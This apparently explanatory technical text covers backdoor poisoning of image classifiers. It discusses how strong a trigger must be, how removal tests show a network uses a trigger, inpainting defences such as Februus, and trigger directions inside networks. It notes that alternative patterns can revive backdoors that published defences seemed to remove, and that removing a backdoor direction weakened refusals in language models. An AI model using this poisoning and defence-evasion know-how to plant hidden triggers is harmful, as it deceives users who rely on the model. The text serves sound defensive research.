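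Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the attack's near-total failure. First, the natural features are very effective. When the team distorted every training image to weaken these features, one network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 86.04 to 76.72 percent, even at the strongest setting. Second, their triggers, a slight warping and a faint computed pattern, changed the pixels of each image differently. To test this, they took the pixel changes from a single image and added them to all the triggered images as a fixed pattern. The fixed patterns had higher success rates than the original triggers at every poison fraction, by more than 30 percentage points at low fractions such as 1 percent, so natural features alone do not explain the failure.

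### How strong a trigger has to be

An attacker can make a trigger easier to learn by increasing its strength, for example by making the square brighter or larger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be at a given poison fraction. Their model has two classes and can be solved exactly. Each image is a point in space. Source-class points scatter around a centre μ and have the label +1, while target-class points scatter around −μ and have the label −1. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction v, and changes its label to −1. The direction v is the trigger and α is its strength. The training data then form three clusters.

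| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Clean target | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

Here π is the poisoned share of the source class, which is twice the poison fraction. The factor of two does not change how the required strength scales.

The classifier gives each point x the score

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

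and assigns it to the source class if the score is positive. The first term is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The second squares the point's position along a direction u, so it can respond strongly to points that lie far out in that direction. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between score and label.

Without feature learning, β is 0 and only the weighted sum and the constant remain. The poisoned cluster has a share proportional to π and lies a distance α along v, so training gives v a weight proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a new image moves the image by α along v and lowers its score by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα². To keep this effect constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

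With feature learning, u points along the trigger, adjusted for how the data scatter. The squared term is then proportional to α² for triggered points, and training gives it a coefficient β proportional to πα². The trigger now changes the score in proportion to πα² × α² = πα⁴, so the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it.

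These results also relate the trigger's required strength to its usefulness. When π is small, membership of the poisoned cluster has a correlation of about √(π/2) with the target label. Without feature learning, the required strength is therefore inversely proportional to this correlation, while with feature learning it is inversely proportional to the correlation's square root. If the correlation halves, the attacker has to double the trigger's strength in the first case and multiply it by about 1.4 in the second.

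Seddik and Seddik cover only dirty-label attacks, but their model extends easily to clean-label ones. Let S be the distance from the origin to μ, measured in standard deviations of the scatter. A larger S means more informative natural features. For small π, the weight on the trigger is proportional to a clean classifier's error on the poisoned points. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker labels source points −1. The clean classifier's average score on these points is S²/(1 + S²), so its average error is (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²). In a clean-label attack, the poisoned points come from the target class, where the average score is −S²/(1 + S²), so the average error is only 1/(1 + S²).

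The weight on the trigger is therefore 1 + 2S² times smaller in the clean-label attack, or 5.5 times smaller at S = 1.5, where the best classifier is about 93 percent accurate. The correlations are almost identical. When π is 1 percent, they are about 0.070 for the dirty-label attack and 0.071 for the clean-label attack. If the attacker distorts the poisoned images until their natural features point to neither class, the error rises to 1 and the weight becomes 3.25 times that of the plain clean-label attack. The direction of this change matches the results of Khaddaj and colleagues for distorted and undistorted images.

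In this model, clean accuracy reveals little because, when π is small, the source class loses almost exactly as much accuracy as the target class gains, so the average hardly changes. As π approaches zero, no trigger strength makes the attack perfect. At S = 1.5, the success rate can't exceed about 98.5 percent, with or without feature learning.

These scaling laws assume Gaussian scatter, unlimited training data, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. The calculation also sets u to the ideal direction instead of training it. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else in one example, its alignment with the trigger was between 64 and 95 percent of the maximum. They estimate that 32 percent is enough for the feature-learning law to dominate when π is 1 percent.

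The paper's formula also implies that an attacker can use a weaker trigger in directions where ordinary images vary little, such as a pixel that is always dark. The opposite claim in the paper's text contradicts its own definition of trigger strength, which is measured relative to the scatter.

Seddik and Seddik based their image tests on pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the centres and scatter of each pair and drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with those values. The required strength followed the predicted powers of about −1/4 and −1/2. Since the points were Gaussian by construction, this result confirms the calculation but doesn't show that real photographs behave the same way.

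On the MNIST pair, with π at 1 percent and α at 1, the reported success rate was 97 percent with feature learning and 15 percent without. For ships and birds, the rates were 53 and 33 percent. The two MNIST classifiers also differed in clean accuracy, at 97 and 85 percent, although the theory predicts no such difference. They must therefore have differed in more than their response to the trigger.

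Seddik and Seddik also compared a neural network whose features were frozen during training with the same network when its features could change. On all three image collections, a weaker trigger was enough for the network with changing features at every poison fraction they tried.

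## How to test use by removing a feature from the image

To find out whether a trained network uses a feature, someone has to change the feature and run the network again.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes, who call a used feature "useful", give a formal definition for a model M whose input is a list of separate features. The model uses feature i if there is at least one input e and one value b for which

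M(e) ≠ M(e with feature i set to b)

If there is no such input, the model doesn't use the feature, and fixing the feature at any value leaves every answer the same.

A single example therefore proves that a model uses a feature, but proving that it doesn't means ruling out every possible input. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show how hard this is by combining two models into a third with a switch, which runs the first model when on and the second when off. The combined model doesn't use the switch if and only if the two models agree on every input, so checking that a feature is unused is as hard as checking that two models are equivalent. There are fast methods for decision trees. For formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are "or" lists of "and" conditions, the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem is at least as hard for neural networks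 with yes/no inputs, because they can represent any such formula.

Images add two difficulties. Removing a red square means its pixels have to show something else. A network's scores also shift slightly when almost any pixel changes, so if we count the scores as the output, nearly every feature is used under the strict definition. A practical test removes the feature in a stated way, measures how much the output changes on a sample of images, and compares this with the effect of other changes of similar size. Such a test can show that a network uses a feature, or put an upper limit on how often the feature matters, but it can't show that the network never uses it.

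One way to measure the change comes from Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*:

Δ = score(x) − score(x without the feature)

Both scores are for the class the network predicts for the original image x. A positive Δ means the feature supported the prediction.

### The procedure

Suppose we want to know whether a network trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data uses the red square.

1. Choose test images that don't belong to class 0 and that the network classifies correctly.
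2. Copy each image and add the red square to the copy, so that the two versions differ only in the square.
3. Run the network on both versions. Record the change in the probability of class 0 and whether the predicted class changes, which counts as a flip.
4. As a control, remove an equal-sized patch from each original image by covering it with a random colour, and record the same two results.
5. Repeat all of this on a clean network with the same design, trained on the same images without the poisoning.

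The tester added the square, so removing it only means going back to the original image. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) recommends using pairs of images with and without the feature whenever the suspicious feature is known in advance. Its example is a timestamp that one hospital prints on its X-ray images.

If every flip in step 3 is to class 0, the share of flips equals the attack success rate on these images. The change in class 0 probability also shows effects too small to cause a flip, but it can be misleading when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, if the square raises the class 0 score by 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, it multiplies the odds of class 0 by about 20. This raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.83, but a probability of 0.0001 only to 0.002. The scores are therefore worth recording too.

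The control patch belongs on images without the square, because a strong trigger could keep the prediction at class 0 whatever else the tester covers. If the square is always in a corner, a control patch in the middle hides more of the animal than one in the corner and causes more flips, so it is best to test one patch in the trigger's position and another in a random position.

The clean network shows how much of the effect is due to the poisoning. A red square might hide a frog's head or happen to make a bird look like an aeroplane, and this would affect both networks. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use the same comparison on language models. They take g, the score of the attacker's target minus the score of the original label, and calculate

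interaction = (g with trigger − g without, backdoored model) − (g with trigger − g without, clean model)

In three dirty-label attacks, g was about 15 to 27 higher for a backdoored model with a triggered input than for a clean model with a clean input. Adding the trigger to a clean model's input raised g by at most 0.7. The interaction between the backdoor and the trigger made up at least 86.6 percent of the total increase in each attack.

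### A worked count

The following made-up results are for 200 images. The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula for shares close to 0 or 100 percent.

| Change to the image | Flips, backdoored network | Flips, clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 190 of 200: 95.0% (91.0 to 97.3%) | 7 of 200: 3.5% (1.7 to 7.0%) |
| Random patch of equal size | 6 of 200: 3.0% (1.4 to 6.4%) | 5 of 200: 2.5% (1.1 to 5.7%) |

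In the backdoored network, the square causes 92 percentage points more flips than the random patch. The interval for this difference depends on how many images flipped in both tests, but at its widest it runs from about 87 to 97 points. In the clean network, the difference is 1 point. Neither the covered pixels nor the square's natural appearance can explain the remaining 91 points, so the backdoored network clearly uses the square.

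Weaker triggers, such as those in many clean-label attacks, require more care. Suppose 15 images flip only with the trigger, 4 flip only with the control patch, and the rest react the same way to both. If the trigger were no more effective than the patch, each of these 19 images would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2 percent of the time. If the trigger flipped none of 200 images, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence that it flips fewer than about 1.5 percent of such images.

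For the average change in score or probability, Wang and Lu use bootstrap intervals. In the simplest version, a computer draws 200 pairs at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats, and calculates their average change. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious editing marks. This is good practice as long as the tester chooses which pairs to discard before seeing the network's output. They also keep only pairs where Δ exceeds a threshold, because they want to study how an effect travels through the network. In a test of how often a network uses a feature, this second filter would exaggerate the result by removing the images on which the feature had no effect.

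### Three choices in every removal test

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining models are based on removing features. The paper traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Each method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises each feature's effect. The red-square test removes one feature at a time by restoring the original pixels, and measures the scores and the predicted class.

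Some of the 26 methods measure the loss instead of the output, which would mix up use and usefulness. For example, removing a red square from a picture of a frog changes a backdoored network's output in the same way whatever the picture's label is. But the loss increases if the label is "class 0", as in the poisoned training data, and decreases if the label is "frog".

### Choosing a replacement

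Often there is no version of the image without the feature, for instance when a photograph already contains a sticker or when the feature is natural. The tester then has to fill the feature's region with something else. Common choices are a flat colour, a blurred version of the same region, random noise, or the output of an inpainter, a generative model that fills holes in pictures.

Covert and colleagues require that the model's output after removal not depend on the removed pixels. A flat colour satisfies this condition, but blurring doesn't, because the blurred region is calculated from the original pixels and still shows large objects such as mountains. In principle, they favour averaging the model's output over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the image. Filling the gap several times with an inpainter and averaging the classifier's outputs approximates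 this.

In an early comparison, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and filled the outlined area in four ways. They then measured how often a standard classifier, Inception-v3, still gave the right species and how similar each filled picture was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

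| Filling | Still classified correctly | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

A grey filling still shows the bird's outline, which may explain why the classifier got more of the grey-filled pictures right than the inpainted ones. Its accuracy was lowest with noise, but noise may also disturb how it processes the rest of the picture, so the low accuracy doesn't make noise the best replacement. Even if the bird were removed perfectly, the classifier might still get some pictures right, because a bird's habitat is a clue to its species.

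Unnatural fillings can also change the output when they cover nothing important. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, while greying out only the background lowered it to 0.003. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey patch placed outside the main object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch.

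The classifier may treat the filling as an object. Agarwal and Nguyen made 500 versions of each of 200 photographs, with random regions greyed out. For about 20.5 percent of these pictures, the classifier's top answer was one of three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a type of mushroom. When the regions were filled by inpainting instead, the top answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of their examples, in which a classifier labels a flatworm with randomly masked regions as a crossword puzzle.

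*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier that tends to predict "healthy" when parts of the image are masked, even if the tumour is still visible. The paper measures this bias by how much masking shifts the model's overall distribution of predictions. The same check works for triggers. If a network assigns 10 percent of ordinary images to class 0, but 25 percent after random patches are masked, the masking itself shifts predictions towards class 0. Black masks are especially risky because some of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues tested used a small black square as the trigger, so covering a region with black could add a trigger instead of removing one.

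Vision transformers are networks that cut an image into tiles. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), they can leave out tiles entirely without causing missingness bias, whereas convolutional networks need a value for every pixel. But leaving out a tile removes everything in it, not just the feature being tested, and the method doesn't work on convolutional networks.

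Inpainters have improved since 2019, but they have weaknesses. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter worked well when it replaced a bird with background, but when it had to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that newer inpainters, when used simply, often put random objects in the gap. Some recent methods therefore learn from pairs of pictures with and without an object. They can also remove visual effects the object causes, if these lie inside the masked area.

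Repeating the test with a very different inpainter helps show whether the filling caused a result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find which ones matter most to descriptions by people and by AI models. The models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The paper then recreated all the edited pictures with an older inpainter of a different type, which sometimes left visible flaws, and the gap remained statistically significant. For a trigger, the tester should also check what data the inpainter was trained on, because one trained on the poisoned images could put part of the trigger back.

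### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses removal to defend against backdoors without knowing the trigger. For every incoming image, it uses a saliency map to find the region that contributed most to the prediction. It cuts out this region, fills the gap with an inpainter trained on clean, unlabelled images, and passes the result to the same backdoored network. Without the inpainting step, accuracy fell by as much as 10 percent.

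Doan and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training data in each of four image collections. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a shirt. Before the defence, every attack had a success rate of 100 percent.

| Images | Attack success rate with Februus | Accuracy on triggered images with Februus | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79%, 90.18% |
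| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78%, 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04%, 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86%, 91.79% |

This removal test gives strong evidence that the networks used the triggers. Most predictions returned to the correct class, rather than just leaving the target class, as they might after any serious damage to the image. The ordinary images serve as a control because Februus also cut out and refilled a region in them. On traffic signs, accuracy on these images fell by about 1.5 percentage points, a larger drop than for the triggered images measured from the same starting point. This is probably because Februus removed the sticker from triggered images but part of the sign itself from ordinary ones.

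Large triggers are harder to replace. On German traffic signs, accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14 percent of the image. At 25 percent, the attack success rate was still only 1.93 percent, but accuracy had dropped to 80.61 percent because the inpainter couldn't fully reconstruct what the trigger had covered.

### When either of two cues is enough

The procedure above excludes images from the target class. Suppose the target class is class 0, aeroplanes, and the tester adds a red square to a picture of an aeroplane. The network predicts class 0 if either the wings or the square is present. Removing either cue alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other remains, so this test would suggest that the network uses neither. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem for an OR function, whose output is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

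Some of the problem can come from what the tester measures. Suppose class 0 starts 3 points behind the best other class, and the wings and the square each add 6 points to class 0's score. If we consider only these two classes, we get the following results.

| Cues in the image | Lead of class 0 | Probability of class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wings and square | 9 | 0.9999 |
| Only one of them | 3 | 0.95 |
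| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |

Removing one cue doesn't flip the prediction and barely changes the probability, but it lowers the score by 6, so recording the scores shows that the network uses the cue. Recording them doesn't help if the network combines the cues at an earlier stage, for example by taking the larger of two signals, because the score then stays the same too.

It is more reliable to test the square on an image without wings, as in step 1. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give a theoretical reason why such an image should exist. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee that prediction. In the example, either the wings or the square alone is enough, so both are relevant. They prove that if a feature is relevant to at least one prediction, there is some input for which changing that feature alone changes the output.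 For the red square, that input could be a picture of a frog.

If the tester can't choose other images, removing cues in groups also works. The Shapley value, the most common summary in Covert and colleagues' list, averages the effect of adding a cue over every order in which the cues could be added. Whichever of the wings and the square is added first gets all the credit, so on average each gets half. This takes a lot of computation when there are many cues. Fifty regions can be present or absent in about 10¹⁵ combinations, so practical methods test only a small sample of them.

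The same problem can occur with two triggers. Doan and colleagues trained a face recognition network to give the same false identity to anyone wearing either a Vietnamese or a British flag. Removing one flag from a picture of someone wearing both would probably leave the answer unchanged.

A removal test always compares a feature's presence with its absence, and the absence can also be evidence for a class. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a collection in which one class has a watermark at the top and the other has it at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class by checking that there is no watermark at the top. Removing the top watermark from an image of the first class would then add evidence for the second class.

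### Features that act only together

Other cues work only in combination. Doan and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to respond to the trigger only on the faces of 50 of 170 people. The attack success rate was 97.95 percent for these people and at most 17.7 percent for the others. A tester who used equal numbers of pictures of all 170 people would find an overall rate of at most about 41 percent. The attack would look mediocre, although it works almost perfectly on the chosen faces. The tester should therefore report results separately for each original class.

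Februus reduced the success rate for the 50 people only to 15.24 percent, with an accuracy of 83.61 percent on the triggered images. Doan and colleagues say that lowering the success rate further was possible but would have reduced accuracy. This may be because the saliency map highlighted parts of the face along with the trigger, since the network needed both.

In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the classifier predict the next class for every digit. The average change in the probability of any single class is then close to zero, because the trigger moves about as many images into each class as out of it. Counting every change in the predicted class, as in step 3, still reveals the effect.

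To find out how two cues A and B combine, a tester can run all four versions of an image and calculate

interaction = output with both − output with only A − output with only B + output with neither

This has the same form as the calculation by Zeng and colleagues. Let the output be 1 if the network predicts the target class and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Remove one cue from an image with both | Add one cue to an image with neither | Interaction |
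|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | No change | Prediction changes | −1 |
| The network needs both cues | Prediction changes | No change | +1 |

Neither adding nor removing cues is enough on its own. For example, if the network responds only when both parts of a trigger are present, adding the parts one at a time will not reveal the trigger.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

If a faint pattern or slight warping covers the entire image, cutting it out would remove everything else too and leave an inpainter with no pixels to work from.

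A tester who knows the trigger may be able to reverse it. Suppose an attacker mixes 90 percent of each pixel's original value x with 10 percent of a pattern t, so the new value is x′ = 0.9x + 0.1t. The tester can recover the original as (x′ − 0.1t) / 0.9, with a rounding error of less than one brightness level. Addition can be harder to undo. If the attacker adds 16 to a pixel with a value of 250, the result is stored as 255, the maximum, and subtracting 16 gives 239 instead of 250. Warping mixes neighbouring pixels and permanently loses fine detail. A tester who adds the trigger avoids these problems by keeping the original images.

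Warping and faint-pattern triggers also need a different control, since they have no patch whose size it could match. A suitable control for a warping trigger is a different random warp that moves the pixels by the same distance on average, and for a faint pattern it is another pattern that changes the pixel values by the same amount. If the control causes as many flips as the trigger, the network is sensitive to such distortions in general, and the test doesn't show that it responds to this trigger in particular.

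A tester who has neither the original image nor the trigger pattern can blur the whole image, which can remove a fine pattern and leave some of the natural content. Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs that the classifier had classified correctly, and it then gave the right class an average probability of 0.32. Blurring therefore also removes a lot of natural information, so the tester should apply the same blur to images known to be free of the trigger and compare the changes. A broad, smooth pattern could still survive the blur, so an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the network ignores the trigger.

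## How to test use by removing a feature inside the network

Cutting a feature out of an image doesn't work if the feature covers the whole picture, as a slight warping does. Inside the network, the same feature can be much more compact. Each layer represents the image as a list of numbers called activations. In ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, the final layer calculates the class scores from just 512 numbers. If a trigger always changes these numbers in a similar way, a tester can undo the change there and use the rest of the network to classify the image.

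### Finding and removing a trigger direction

Let h(x) be the representation of image x at a chosen layer. The tester runs the network on each image with and without the trigger, subtracts one representation from the other, and averages the results:

r = average of [h(x with the trigger) − h(x)]

The trigger direction r is the mean activation on the triggered images minus the mean activation on the same images without the trigger. Because each pair of images differs only in the trigger, their natural content cancels out.

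Here is a made-up example with two images and only two activations.

| Image | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Either version after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (6, 4) | (1.92, −1.44) |
| B | (1, 2) | (4, 6) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Mean | (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (0.80, −0.60) |

The trigger direction is r = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The following formula, called a projection, removes it from a representation h:

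h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The term r̂ · h measures how far h extends along the direction. For image A with the trigger, it is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8, so h′ = (6, 4) − 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, −1.44). Without the trigger, r̂ · h is 1.8 and h′ is the same, so later layers receive the same vector whether or not the image had the trigger.

The tester could instead subtract r, which turns (6, 4) back into (3, 0), the representation of the original image. This only makes sense for images that have the trigger, since it would turn the clean version of A into (0, −4). The projection works on any image, but it also erases natural differences along the direction. After projection, a clean image at (3.6, 0.8) and image A would have the same representation.

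Real triggers shift different images by different amounts. If the trigger moved A to (6.5, 3.5) and B to (3.5, 6.5), r would still be (3, 4), but the projection would move triggered A to (2.48, −1.86) and leave part of the trigger's effect in place.

A tester can also make the removal permanent by editing the network's weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, the tester replaces W with W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The product then has no component along r̂ for any input.

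### Trigger directions in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used this method on vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and keep a separate representation, called a token, for each tile. An additional class token gathers information from the whole image, and the network bases its prediction on that token. Each layer adds its output to the tokens, so removing a direction from everything the layers add removes it from the whole network.

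The team used backdoored models from BackdoorBench, a public collection. All had the same standard design with 12 blocks of layers, and their poison fractions were 1, 5 or 10 percent. Each model classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes). All the attacks were dirty-label with a single target class. Some triggers were fixed patches, and one (Blended) was a faint picture mixed into the whole image. Others were diffuse or varied from image to image, such as slight warping (WaNet) or a reduced range of colours (BPP).

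For each model, Karayalçin and colleagues estimated a direction at every layer, then chose one of these directions and removed it from the weights throughout the network. They also tried changing the representations at a single layer, adding the direction for clean images and subtracting it for triggered ones. The table gives averages for the 33 models whose attack success rate was at least 90 percent before these changes.

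| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Attack success rate, before and after removal | 97.6%, 0.3% | 96.9%, 15.9% | 99.0%, 1.3% |
| Clean accuracy, before and after removal | 95.4%, 93.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| Accuracy on triggered images, before and after removal | 2.3%, 84.6% | 2.6%, 51.4% | 0.8%, 56.4% |
| Clean images assigned to the target class after adding the direction to all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
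| Accuracy on triggered images after subtracting the direction from all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% |

Removing the direction lowered the attack success rate to below 5 percent for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. Adding it to clean images usually made the networks predict the target class. These results, which cover warping and other diffuse triggers, are strong evidence that the networks use the direction.

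Accuracy on triggered images remained well below accuracy on clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the trigger distorting the image. Running a clean network on the same triggered images would show how much the distortion alone lowers accuracy.

The exception was Blended on CIFAR-100. At a poison fraction of 5 percent, it still had a success rate of 53.9 percent after removal. Its trigger is a faint picture that looks different in every tile, so the network has to detect different patterns in different places, and a single direction may not capture them all. But removal worked for the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

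The effect of a direction also depends on the layer. For fixed triggers, adding the direction to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers, before the network had moved information about the trigger between tiles. Adding it to the class token alone had little effect in those layers, but the effect then rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for WaNet, BPP and another faint trigger than for fixed patches. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect faint, widespread changes in each tile separately, while a fixed pattern requires detectors tied to a position. They found a similar contrast between a patch and a warping trigger in two other transformer designs.

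### Trigger directions in convolutional networks

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, ran a similar experiment on convolutional networks with seven attacks at a poison fraction of 10 percent. They estimated each direction from 100 pairs of images and subtracted it at one of five points in the network. In more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtracting the direction at the best point brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1 percentage point of clean accuracy. The worst result was for a trigger that varied with the image, where accuracy reached 84.1 percent, compared with a clean accuracy of 97.5 percent.

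Subtracting the direction for the warping trigger worked poorly at the first two points and best at the third. The best point for each attack was similar across image collections and network designs. A test at only one layer could therefore miss a feature that the network uses, so testers should try several layers. They should choose the layer using one set of images and report the result on another, because picking the best of five results on the same images would exaggerate the effect.

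Both studies relied on knowing the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimated its internal effect from clean images alone. They worked with the representation just before the class scores. For each class k, they looked for the shortest shift s that, when added to the representation of every clean image, makes the network assign them all to class k:

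(wₖ − wⱼ) · (h(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image x and every other class j

Here wₖ and wⱼ are the weights that turn the representation into the scores for the two classes. The left side is class k's score minus class j's score after the shift, apart from a constant.

Backdoor training tends to make the target class easier to reach, so the target class's shift should be unusually short. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over all ten classes, while the next shortest shift was 0.44 standard deviations shorter. In a clean network, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average. The target class's shift closely resembled the change that the real trigger caused.

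Iwahana and colleagues then trained the network further on a small set of clean images, so that it would still give the correct class after the shift. The table shows averages over six attacks on ResNet-18.

| Images | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 2.4% | 93.7%, 92.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.0%, 2.4% | 94.2%, 93.9% |
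| TinyImageNet | 99.8%, 0.4% | 62.2%, 58.9% |

This defence is more practical than the one in the transformer study, because a defender rarely knows the trigger. But it is weaker evidence of what the original network used. Further training can change weights throughout the network, so the fall in the success rate can't be attributed to one direction. The transformer study changed the weights only by removing a single direction.

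### Different patterns with the same internal effect

Different image patterns could produce a similar change inside the network. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether a backdoor survives when a network no longer responds to its original trigger. They first confirmed that the trigger direction controls the output in a ResNet-18 with a patch trigger. This is the direction in which the trigger shifts the network's internal representation of an image. They moved the representations of 100 CIFAR-10 images along it in small steps. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7 percent to about 90 percent after 60 percent of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100 percent after the full shift.

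They then repaired backdoored networks with two published defences, BAN and NAD, and tested the repaired networks with the original trigger and with alternative patterns that shift the representation in the same direction. Chance level in these tests is about 10 percent.

| Original trigger | After BAN: original, alternative | After NAD: original, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7%, 80.9% | 8.9%, 63.4% |
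| Warping | 8.6%, 82.0% | 10.4%, 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4%, 87.5% | 7.9%, 79.1% |
| Varies with the image | 21.1%, 74.2% | 10.4%, 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would conclude that most of these repairs had succeeded. Similarly, removing a red square from the image can show that a network responds to that square, but not which other patterns would have the same effect.

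It is less clear that the alternative patterns work because of the backdoor. They were made separately for each image, like ordinary adversarial examples, which can fool clean networks too. Before any repair, ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target class succeeded on 98.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images for the patch attack, although they were made without using the trigger direction. Abad and colleagues checked that clean networks don't respond to the original triggers, but not how clean networks respond to patterns made specially for them. A better control would make such patterns for a clean network with the same design, and for other classes in the backdoored network. If these patterns succeeded equally often, the backdoor would not be needed to explain the result.

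Removing the trigger direction from the network can also test whether the original trigger and the alternative patterns share a mechanism. They probably do if the removal stops both from working but does not stop ordinary adversarial examples aimed at other classes.

### Is the effect specific to the trigger?

Removing any direction changes the representation, so an internal test needs a control, just as a test that covers part of an image does. A randomly chosen direction is too weak a control. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction accounts for about 1/512 of the variation on average, so removing it will rarely change a prediction.

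A better control is the direction of the harmless patch or warp used as the control in an image test, estimated in the same way as the trigger direction. If removing the control direction lowers the attack success rate as much as removing the trigger direction does, the result is not specific to the trigger. If the tester adds directions instead of removing them, both should have the same length.

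As with Februus, the tester should also check that after removal the network classifies most triggered images correctly, rather than just assigning them to any class other than the target.

### Directions shared with natural features

A trigger that makes a network predict "aeroplane" may do so partly through activations that also respond to real aeroplanes. Removing the trigger's direction would then stop the backdoor, but also make the network worse at recognising aeroplanes.

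The appendix of the transformer study suggests that removing a feature can stop a network from recognising the target class while only slightly lowering its overall accuracy. For a patch trigger called TrojanNN on CIFAR-100, at a poison fraction of 5 percent, removal lowered the attack success rate from 99.7 to 0 percent and clean accuracy from 83.1 to 81.6 percent. Recall, evidently the share of the target class's own images that the network recognised, fell from 90 to 0 percent. For the warping trigger, recall fell from 75 to 14 percent. With 100 equal classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

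Testers should report accuracy on clean images of the target class separately. If that accuracy falls sharply after the removal, a low attack success rate may only mean that the network no longer predicts that class for any image.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a similar problem in language models. Removing a backdoor direction made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing them. Protecting only the main refusal direction was not enough, because much of the overlap lay outside it, so the team protected four directions.

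Their formula can be adapted to a single representation. Let u be the part of r̂ that remains after subtracting its components along the protected directions. The removal becomes

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) u / |u|²

where |u| is the length of u. In the two-number example, suppose the first activation is the one to protect. Then u = (0, 0.8), and triggered image A changes from (6, 4) to (6, −4.5). The first activation stays at 6, and the component along r̂ is 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 4.5 = 0, as intended.

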